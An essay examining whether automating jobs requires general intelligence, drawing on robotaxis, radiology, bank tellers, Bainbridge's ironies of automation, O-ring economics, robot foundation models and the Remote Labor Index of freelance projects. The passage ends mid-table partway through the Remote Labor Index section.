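Driving into a closed road is a different kind of mistake from braking too late. A person can tell that someone is trying to keep traffic out even if they have never seen that arrangement of cones, lights and parked trucks. A self-driving car has to recognise this from its training, and its map is least useful here because the road has changed. Cars running the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, which may be why three of them entered the same closure.

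Waymo's cars are replacing some drivers. They give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If a driver completes two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week, and every passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi, that is the work of about 6,000 drivers. Waymo can do this without automating all driving because it chooses the cities, roads and weather its cars drive in. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. A Level 5 car, which could drive without human input under all conditions, doesn't exist yet, according to IIHS. Musk's remark may still be true of Level 5.

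### The AI effect

After Deep Blue's victory, critics said it had only calculated by brute force, not really thought. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, had noticed that whenever a program succeeded at a task, people stopped regarding that task as a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. This habit of redefining intelligence is known as the AI effect.

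As with the telephone exchange, Tesler's rule may make the one-task claim untestable, because under it every machine that succeeds does so without intelligence. People who believe that translation takes general intelligence can protect their claim in a similar way, by saying that any program that translates isn't *really* translating.

It can still be reasonable to change one's mind about whether a task requires general intelligence. In 1958 the only good chess players were people, and they used abilities that were useful for much else. Deep Blue was new evidence that chess could be played well without those abilities. But it is a mistake to change what "intelligence" means after seeing which machine won. If the word means general intelligence throughout, the test is what else the machine can do, regardless of how impressed anyone feels.

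Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so chess supports the one-task claim about as well as any single case could. The models that translate Bar-Hillel's sentence can do thousands of other things, and no narrow machine has matched them on sentences of that kind. If the task is high-quality translation of any text, then translation is evidence against the claim. It isn't proof, because there may be a narrow method that nobody has tried very hard to find now that the broad one works.

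It is still unclear whether driving needs general intelligence. Waymo's cars can only drive, which is evidence that it doesn't, but they get help from remote workers and from a component trained with Gemini, and they don't currently drive on freeways. California wants proof that they can reliably deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Driving will look more like chess if Waymo can provide that proof by training the cars on more examples of cones and closures, and more like translation if the cars need a model that can work out what an unfamiliar obstruction is for.

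## The part of a job that machines leave to people

One objection to the one-job claim is that narrow machines can seem to do a whole job when people are handling the exceptions, the cases the machines' makers didn't prepare them for. A Waymo car that can't interpret a junction can request help from a remote worker, and self-checkouts have an attendant nearby. On this view, automation still relies on general intelligence, which people supply.

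That is true of a great many machines. How many jobs it protects depends on how much of people's time the exceptions take up.

### The operator's leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined this arrangement in the control rooms of industrial plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

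The two main tasks left to people are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output level with very few adjustments, but after enough time spent only watching, they may overshoot like a beginner and make the output swing around the target. Takeovers also tend to happen in unusual conditions, so they require more skill than routine operation.

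Watching the machine is no easier, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people can't pay useful attention to a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also has to judge whether the computer is right, even though the company installed it because it controls the plant better than the operator does.

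Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. She made an exception for plants that can shut themselves down simply and inexpensively when something goes wrong, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Her argument is good evidence that the leftover work takes skill. It is weaker evidence about how many people do that work, since one skilled operator may look after equipment that used to need several.

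### People behind the software

*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) describes people who, unlike operators in a control room, are invisible to the customers of automated services. Gray and Suri spent five years studying online piecework in the United States and India, and their team did more than 200 interviews.

Gray and Suri give the example of Uber's identity check, in which software compares a photograph drivers take of themselves with the one on file. If a driver has shaved off his beard, the software may find no match and suspend his account. It then sends both pictures to a worker, perhaps in Hyderabad, who has a short time to decide whether they show the same man. Gray and Suri reported that about one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, depended on such a check.

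Other workers labelled pictures so that image-recognition software could learn from them. That work is part of the setup and ends when the software is good enough, but people have to handle exceptions for as long as the service runs. Gray and Suri doubted that the need for people would ever disappear entirely, because companies keep finding new uses for AI that it can't yet manage alone. They called this the "paradox of automation's last mile".

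As with teleoperated robots, a person may be doing the hardest part of the work, but the hidden workforce can be small. If an identity check takes half a minute, 13,000 checks a day take about 108 hours, which is enough work for fourteen people on eight-hour shifts. Checking every pickup by hand at that speed would take about 1,350 people. Uber might never have paid for that, in which case the software added fourteen jobs without replacing anyone.

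### Twenty steps at 99%

A machine can be very reliable at each step of a job and still often fail at the whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the machine gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

| Reliability at each step | 20-step job succeeds | 100-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
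| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

This is one reason AI agents that handle single steps well can fail at whole projects. The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. If they all happen on the same few odd jobs, only 1% of jobs go wrong instead of 18%. The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. If someone catches and fixes nine out of ten, the effective reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 20-step job succeeds 98% of the time. People make mistakes at individual steps too, and they get through long jobs partly by noticing them. A worker who checks a machine's output can therefore be very valuable, even if she does none of the steps herself.

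In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production and wages on the same kind of multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 although the rest of the shuttle was working. In a simplified version,

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the value of the product if every task goes perfectly and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. If nine tasks are perfect and the tenth has a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its value.

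Suppose a product would be worth $1,000 if perfect, but people do all ten tasks with a quality of 0.9, so it is worth $349. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them at 0.99, which raises the value to $822. The woman doing the tenth task works as she did before, but if she improved from 0.9 to 0.95, she would now add $46 to the value of each product, compared with $19 before the machines came.

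Automating most of a job can therefore make the remaining human work more valuable. It also increases the loss from using a bad machine for that work. If the firm replaced this worker, now at 0.95, with a machine that managed only 0.8, it would lose $137 on every product, so the machine would have to be at least that much cheaper per product than the worker. By the same reasoning, engineers have more to gain from improving a machine for the tenth task once the other nine are done almost perfectly. The model explains why people can remain in the last task for a long time, but it doesn't predict how many people that task will employ.

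### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would be better at the work within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking only about analysing images.

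The ten years have passed, and the United States now has about 10% more radiologists than it did at the start, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* reports that the number of radiologists rose about 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans. ASU's *Radiologists*, a careers page, gives a lower total of about 32,450 jobs in 2025, but that figure comes from a different count, so it doesn't show a decline.

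Radiologists have kept their jobs while many of them use AI. Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of American radiologists used AI in their practice, and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* also puts the share at roughly half. Use can be much higher where an employer provides the tools. Antonopoulos reports that 91% of radiologists in one network of 20 centres had used them.

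Exceptions are part of the reason these tools haven't replaced radiologists. Mousa explains that most of the tools look for a single condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover an ordinary day. A tool's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from a hospital where its developers didn't test it. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks in the image.

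Law and insurance would also protect radiologists' jobs, even if a machine made no mistakes. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but the AuntMinnie article that quotes him disputes this. As long as the rules require a doctor, we can't determine from the number of radiologists how much of their reading a machine could do.

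Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and more on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who work remotely presumably spend far more of their time reading. Herpfer infers that automating one or two of a doctor's tasks just leaves more time for the others, and that the job won't go away until AI can do them all.

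The second half of that is true by definition, but the first half depends on demand. If machines did all the reading, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. Hospitals would need all 100 only if the number of scans rose by about 56% and the other tasks grew in proportion. Imaging has grown that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, reading became much faster, and the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Between 2018 and early 2025, caseloads grew by 25%. With growth of that size, 80 of the 100 would keep their jobs.

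Researchers disagree about whether the use of medical imaging has been rising or falling. The Harvard economist David Cutler argued in 2026 that falling use had helped prevent a shortage of radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that the main study he relied on stops at 2016 and that CT and MRI use has grown substantially since. The reply seems right about the period that matters here, since nearly all the AI tools came after 2016.

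Radiology also supports Bainbridge's warning about monitoring. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists looked for breast cancer with the help of software that marked suspicious areas. They found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without the software found 68%. The difference was greatest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because the doctors assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Today's software is much better, but the problem remains because doctors have even less reason to doubt a program that is nearly always right. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which detections are false alarms.

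### Bank tellers after the cash machine

Bank tellers are the other common example of workers whose jobs survived automation. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife (2015).

The economist James Bessen's explanation, summarised in Conversable Economist (2015), is that each branch now needed fewer tellers, so branches cost less to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less time handing out cash and more time sorting out customers' financial problems. Conversable Economist adds that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the same period, so the machines were not the only reason banks opened more branches.

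Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, while the number of branches in cities grew by over 40%. Two-thirds of the tellers in 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93% of the original number, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. Cash machines did replace tellers, in the sense that each branch needed fewer of them, but the expansion of banking hid this loss, much as the growth in telephone calls hid the replacement of operators until 1930.

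The expansion then ended. The country had about 600,000 tellers by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035. Customers can now deposit a cheque by photographing it with a phone, and banks have been closing branches.

Oks blames the iPhone for this decline. As The Algorithmic Bridge summarises his argument, cash machines automated tasks inside the branch, whereas phones made the branch itself unnecessary. Phones could replace tellers without matching them at calming an angry customer or explaining a strange charge, because most people stopped coming in. This is a serious problem for the objection, which assumes that a machine must learn to do the human part of a job before the worker can go. Sometimes the remaining work exists only because of how a firm is organised, and a different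 way of providing the service removes it.

### Pooling the exceptions

Where exceptions still need a person, one person can handle them for several machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects banks to employ fewer tellers partly because of video kiosks, where a customer at a cash machine talks to a teller through a webcam. One teller can then serve several branches from one place.

Suppose ten bank branches each need a person for six minutes in every hour, at unpredictable times. If the bank puts one person in each branch, it pays ten people who are idle for 90% of the day. If the staff help every branch remotely from one room, three people are enough about 99% of the time, because more than three branches rarely need help at once. The bank can then cut seven of the ten jobs without making the machines any more capable.

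The same reasoning applies to a call centre. Imagine one that employs 100 people, and suppose that machines take over 85% of the calls. The number of people it still needs is

staff = 100 × (1 − a) × r

where a is the share of calls that machines handle and r is the length of the remaining calls compared with the old average. If the remaining calls are of average length, r is 1 and 15 people remain. Machines probably take the easy calls first, though. If the ones they leave take three times the average, 45 people remain. A company that reports automating 85% of its calls may therefore have automated only 55% of the work.

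Both results are large reductions, even though no machine in the example does the whole job. The reductions could be smaller in practice. Callers who have spent five minutes failing to explain their problem to a machine may have to start again with a person, which makes r larger. Instant answers may also encourage people to call more often. If the number of calls doubled and the mix stayed the same, the centre would need 30 or 90 people.

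Pooling works only if the machine can tell which cases to pass on, because it won't pass on an exception that it mistakes for an ordinary case. IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease and can legally work without a doctor reading the image, operates under strict conditions. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and there must be two photographs of the back of the eye, each sharp enough and correctly centred. If the picture is poor, the program has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist. This narrow program only needs to detect that an image is outside its limits, not understand why. Detecting exceptions is much harder on a public road or in a complaint about a bill, where nobody can list the limits in advance.

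The person who handles an exception also has to understand it without having seen it begin. Reading a blurred photograph takes little background, but the plant operators Bainbridge described needed much more. When they controlled a plant by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. One person can't easily keep that kind of knowledge about twenty plants at once.

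### Ten economists instead of thirty-five

Jason Furman applied similar reasoning to highly educated staff. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, and it had about 35 people during that time. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with current AI could do most of what the council did then. AI would do most of the analysis and drafting. "This is not complete automation", he writes, because the ten would still attend meetings, speak to the press and Congress, and test their ideas on other economists.

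Jason Furman doesn't think the jobs that remain are the ones that take the most intelligence. As a junior staff member at the Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s, he tracked data, wrote memos and helped with speeches, and he thinks AI could now do 95% of that job under the direction of senior people. The other 5% was looking after the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips, which included finding him a new tie when he spilled something on his. Furman says he was no smarter as chair of the council, but he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying and making speeches. Junior staff at the National Economic Council run meetings and build coalitions, so he thinks they are probably safer than some senior economists at his old council, even though the two White House offices hire similar people.

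Furman warns that the essay contains almost no data, and many of his former colleagues disliked the claim. Nobody has run the council this way. He also limits the claim to reproducing what the council did, which is easier than deciding what it should do next. Still, he knows from experience how its staff spent their time, and even if his estimate were too low by a factor of two, the council would need only 20 of its 35 people.

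Some of the work he reserves for people isn't too unusual for a machine. A president may want advice from someone he can question, trust and dismiss, however good the machine's memo is. Better AI might not change that preference. But the preference does little for the other 25, because a president needs only a few such advisers.

The ten also need a way to gain their experience. Furman says he wouldn't be the person he is without the intensive experience and mentoring of that first job, and a council of ten would have far fewer such jobs to offer. Bainbridge had the same concern about control rooms, where the operators of automated plants in 1983 had learned by running them by hand. An employer that stops hiring beginners saves their salaries at once, but may not run short of experienced people until years later.

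## Whether automating narrow work now takes a broadly trained model

The AI that Furman thinks could do 95% of his first job is the kind of large language model that other people use to plan holidays or fix programs, rather than a machine built to write economic memos. Employers now use such models for many tasks that look narrow, which is the basis for a second objection to the idea that automation doesn't need general intelligence.

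Some narrow tasks draw on language, common sense and planning. To answer a customer who writes, "It came, but it's the wrong one again," a machine has to find out what the customer ordered, connect "again" with an earlier mistake, and choose between a refund and a replacement. Fixing a program often means working out what the programmer wanted it to do, and tidying a shelf means knowing what belongs on it. According to the objection, the cheapest way to automate such tasks is to build a broadly trained model and then apply it to the narrow task.

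The claim that automating narrow work now takes a broadly trained model could mean that engineers need such a model to build the automation, or that the system doing the work must itself be broad. People often merge the two claims, but a company could use a large, broadly trained model to build a narrow one, such as a small model that only answers questions about parcels.

### How breadth lowers the setup cost

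A broadly trained language model gets to a new task in roughly these steps:

1. Developers train it to predict the next word in many kinds of text, from which it picks up general knowledge, such as how refunds work.
2. A user describes a task in ordinary words or gives a few examples, such as five customer messages and the department that should handle each. The model treats these as the start of a text and continues it, without any further training.
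3. If the results aren't good enough, developers train the model a little more on examples of the task. Engineers call this fine-tuning, and it usually takes far fewer examples than training a model from nothing.

In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) traces the approach to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, and could translate or answer trivia questions without being specially trained to do either.

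It isn't obvious that data about other tasks should help with this one. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue against general systems, but they give a statistical reason why it can. Suppose someone measures k unrelated quantities, each with a random error of the same typical size, and gets x₁ to xₖ. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein's paradox is that with three or more quantities, another rule has a smaller total squared error on average. If the errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the rule is

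estimate of quantity i = (1 − (k − 2) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₖ²)) × xᵢ

With measurements of 1, 2 and 2, the squares add up to 9, so the rule shrinks each estimate by a ninth. Each estimate depends on all three measurements, even though the quantities are unrelated.

Language models are far more complicated than this, so the paradox only shows that pooling unrelated data *can* help. It also concerns total error, so the estimate of any one quantity may get worse, which matters to an employer with only one task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument ignores computation, and that a general system may need much more of it than specialised ones.

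Sharing makes that cost bearable. If a broad model costs B to train and c to adapt to each task, while a narrow machine costs F to set up for each task, the broad model is the cheaper way to prepare for k tasks when

k > B / (F − c)

With B at $100 million, c at $10,000 and F at $200,000, that means more than 526 tasks. Few employers have that many, but the developer can spread B over thousands of customers through its fees. Each employer's break-even calculation then includes a small setup cost and a higher running cost. If the model needs only an afternoon of writing instructions, automating even a rare task can be worth the setup cost.

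### Software engineers and compilers

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, apply this kind of reasoning to software in *How to fully automate software engineering*. Models already outperformed most engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet their users had to supervise them closely. They attribute this partly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program grades the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. It tended to produce models that were very good at the tasks they had practised but didn't carry the skill over to others.

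Erdil and colleagues think the cause is a shortage of varied data rather than a fault in the method. They propose training models on records of professionals at work, then having them practise in a wide range of realistic simulated workplaces. This practice is hard to grade. A program can check whether a bug fix passes a set of tests, but it can't easily score whether the code will be simple to maintain, or whether the model has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want.

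They conclude that fully replacing software engineers will take a "drop-in remote worker" that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. They therefore expect software engineering to be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates and one of the last that it fully automates.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs train their models. Models have also improved greatly since May 2025, so the weaknesses that Erdil and colleagues list are partly out of date. Their argument is about automating a whole job, however, and one of their own examples suggests a different answer for single tasks. Compilers, the programs that turn human-readable code into the instructions a processor runs, now write nearly all of those instructions. A narrow program can do this because programming languages have exact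 rules. The case for breadth is much stronger for the earlier step of turning a vague request into code.

### Brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Robots are a useful test of the objection because much of their work is physical. A conventional robot cell for sorting car parts such as brackets works much like the Unimate. A vibrating feeder shakes the brackets until they lie the same way, a track brings each one to the same point, and an arm with a gripper made for that bracket moves it to a fixed position. Such a cell can be fast and very reliable, but a different bracket may need a new feeder and a new gripper.

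In 2023 Google tried another method with a model called RT-2. Its researchers took a language model that could also process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 could then use a camera image and a written instruction to set the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The broad training had already covered what a banana looks like, so the demonstrations mainly had to teach movement. Roboticists call this type of model a vision-language-action model.

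Google DeepMind's newest model of this type is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada calls the company's most capable (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The Chinese journalist 宋 describes its trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 2026). A humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. A second Gemini model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

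The robot could take the loose parts without a feeder to line them up. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apollo 2's maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of further training had greatly improved performance and that little of the gain was lost on the real line. Setup took less work than building a cell might have, but it still included weeks of training for one task.

DeepMind described the trial as a proof of concept and didn't publish the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. If the 96% refers to single brackets, and a container needs ten, the robot would fill only about 66% of containers without a mistake, and somebody would have to find the others. The robot's success rate also varies a lot between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An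 earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on these tasks.

### Language models at the controls

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. It got five practice attempts at each task, after which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with a different room, layout and lighting.

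OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought, playing a tune on a toy piano and adding on an abacus. Five practice runs is very little setup for an industrial task like the conveyor one, though a simulated factory leaves out many of the things that go wrong in a real one.

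None of the models could reliably load a dishwasher. In 90 attempts between them, they got five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A person who can find a checkmate and play a tune can nearly always put a plate in a rack, so these models have a wide range of abilities, but not the same range as a person. In another simulation, in October 2026, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. If the objection is right about a task, the machine needs some general intelligence, but not necessarily as much as a person has.

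That October simulation also compared four general models with Paimon, a model made for controlling robots. The general models scored higher on following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four scored lower than Paimon on physical handling, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking goods.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published in late November, ranks two language models, both newer than the four in the October test, above every dedicated robot model in an index that combines many benchmarks. Playground found that Astra and Fable 5.2 were much better at controlling robots than their coding skill and general ability would predict, while other new models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, were not. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, suspects that some labs have been training their language models specifically for robots. If so, part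 of the lead comes from specialised training within a broad model, but public results can't confirm it.

### Cost, speed and reliability

Broad models need little preparation, but they are expensive and slow to run on robots. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026), Vasily Toropov of Toloka, a company that supplies AI training data, compared GPT-6 Astra with conventional control software on a two-armed robot. In the harder of two tests, which involved selecting the right object, Astra succeeded three times as often as the conventional software, but each attempt cost about $5.

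| Test | Machine | Success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz (宋) | Gemini Robotics 2.5, with a second Gemini model | 96% | not published |
| Selecting objects (Toropov) | GPT-6 Astra | 90%, against 30% for conventional software | about $5 an attempt |
| Following instructions in simulation (新智元) | a general language model | 90% | about 32 minutes on average |
| Hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark (Playground) | the best language model | about 10% | about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task |

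The tasks are too different for the table to rank the machines, but it shows that the language models are much slower than a production line. Williams notes that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

Running cost matters more the more often a task repeats. Suppose a language model needs almost no setup and costs $5 each time, while a purpose-built cell costs $200,000 to set up and then $0.20 each time. The cell saves $4.80 per repetition, so it becomes cheaper after about 42,000 repetitions. A line that handles one part a minute for 16 hours a day would reach that number in about 43 days. A workshop that does the task ten times a day would need more than eleven years.

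Prices may fall quickly. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about $12 each instead of $115. This estimate extrapolates from three months of unusually fast progress. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of those tasks. But if the $5 in the example fell to $0.50, the cell would need about 667,000 repetitions to be worth building. Purpose-built machines would still make sense for the busiest lines, but for far fewer of the others.

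### AlphaFold and small copies of large models

Supporters of specialisation can point to difficult tasks that narrow systems already do better than any broad model or person. RethinkX's main example is AlphaFold, which one of its creators calls deep but narrow. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million.

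AlphaFold shows that a task can be very hard for people without requiring breadth. But the problems it solves all take the same form, and its developers could train it on well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had already determined. Customers' messages vary widely, and many have no single right answer. AlphaFold does little to answer the objection, which was never about tasks like protein folding.

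Engineers can use a large model to train a much smaller one, a method called distillation. They have the large model answer, say, 100,000 customer messages, discard the bad answers, and train the small model to imitate the rest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its model R1, to train a model about a hundredth of R1's size. The small model solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. This is good evidence that a model doing one kind of work can be far smaller than the model whose answers it was trained on, but poor evidence that engineers can do without broad training. R1 was itself broadly trained, and DeepSeek built the small model from an existing language model.

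What counts as specialised also depends on the definition. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks. By that standard, a program that only recommends videos is specialised even if it has trillions of parameters. A large language model is also specialised if outside users can reach it only through a web form that sorts complaints. A firm can therefore follow the researchers' advice to deploy specialised systems while using the broadest model on the market.

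They give this advice mostly for safety and reliability. A program that sorts complaints doesn't need access to the internet or the company's files, so an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. Broad models learn from huge, varied collections of web pages, where text planted to corrupt the model is hard to find and remove. Engineers can also test a component much more thoroughly if they can say exactly what it should do. For example, computer scientists have studied SHA-256, a widely used function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, for decades.

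These are good reasons to prefer a narrow machine where one will do. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues admit that some tasks, such as drafting emails and translating, are extremely hard to specify, and the objection is about tasks of this kind. They also warn that a tool can be fitted too closely to one setting. A model that handles only parcels will be little use if the firm starts selling insurance, and the firm's engineers will probably go back to the large model to make a new one.

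### What has to be in the machine at work

Building automation for open-ended language work currently seems to require a broadly trained model. Even the small models that do such work well usually start as broad models or are trained using them. The claim that the model doing the work must itself be broad is much weaker, and robotics shows why an employer might not want it to be. Williams points out that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably need a small model in case its internet connection failed. He expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulated environments and training data for other models. Astra would then help build the robot's software without controlling the robot.

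Google already offers smaller models for robots. One version of Gemini Robotics 2 runs on the robot's own computer and can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). Another model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can judge from video when to stop pouring a cup of coffee. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy on tasks of this kind, close to that of much larger models, at four times the speed. Although these two models are smaller, they still handle many tasks, so they are not narrow.

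A small model may be enough to automate a task if its builders can foresee nearly all the variation it will meet, as with brackets in a bin. If they can't, the small model can pass exceptions to a large one, much as bank machines pass theirs to a teller on a screen. If the small model costs $0.001 a message, the large one costs $0.10, and 5% of messages are exceptions, a thousand messages cost $6, compared with $100 if the large model handles them all. This works only if the small model can detect the exceptions.

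A large model can take a few seconds to answer a customer, but a robot that is losing its grip on a plate has to react before Astra can plan the next movement. The information it needs to handle slipping plates therefore has to be stored on board.

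## How much paid work general models complete unaided

A robot's onboard model or a program that sorts complaints does work that somebody has already chosen and prepared for it. Replacing a person who works at a computer often means handing over a larger job, such as a whole project described by a client. Since late 2025, researchers have been testing how often broadly trained models can finish such projects without help. A dishwasher is evidence that a machine can do a task without being intelligent, and the new tests address the reverse question of whether a machine that reasons extremely well can therefore do most paid work.

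### Near-perfect scores on a test of learning

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's ARC test, uses small games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win, and they are scored on how many actions they need compared with humans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI adds that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

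If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet defines it, this score is much better evidence of it than winning at chess. But according to MindStudio, OpenAI tested Astra with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, then compared the result with scores older models got under less favourable conditions. MindStudio also says the ARC Prize team cautioned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

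Astra completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work. Its strong results on the tests discussed earlier therefore don't mean that it can finish most of the work people do at computers.

### 240 freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each sample contained the client's brief, any files needed for the job and the finished product. After discarding incomplete or unsuitable samples and adding some work from other sources, they had 240 projects.

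The projects include 3D models of products, floor plans, animated adverts, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

Each project goes to an AI agent, which is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs and editing files. The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver a finished product without human help. Reviewers then compare it with the freelancer's version and choose one of three ratings:

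1. It is worse than the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. Three reviewers rate each product, and the majority decides. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably sometimes do worse than the first, so a human score on this test might not be 100%.

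In October 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Almost half of the failures were amateurish. More than a third were incomplete, such as a video that stopped too early, and some failed in several ways. The successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and adverts, report writing and looking up data.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best agent's model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
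|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
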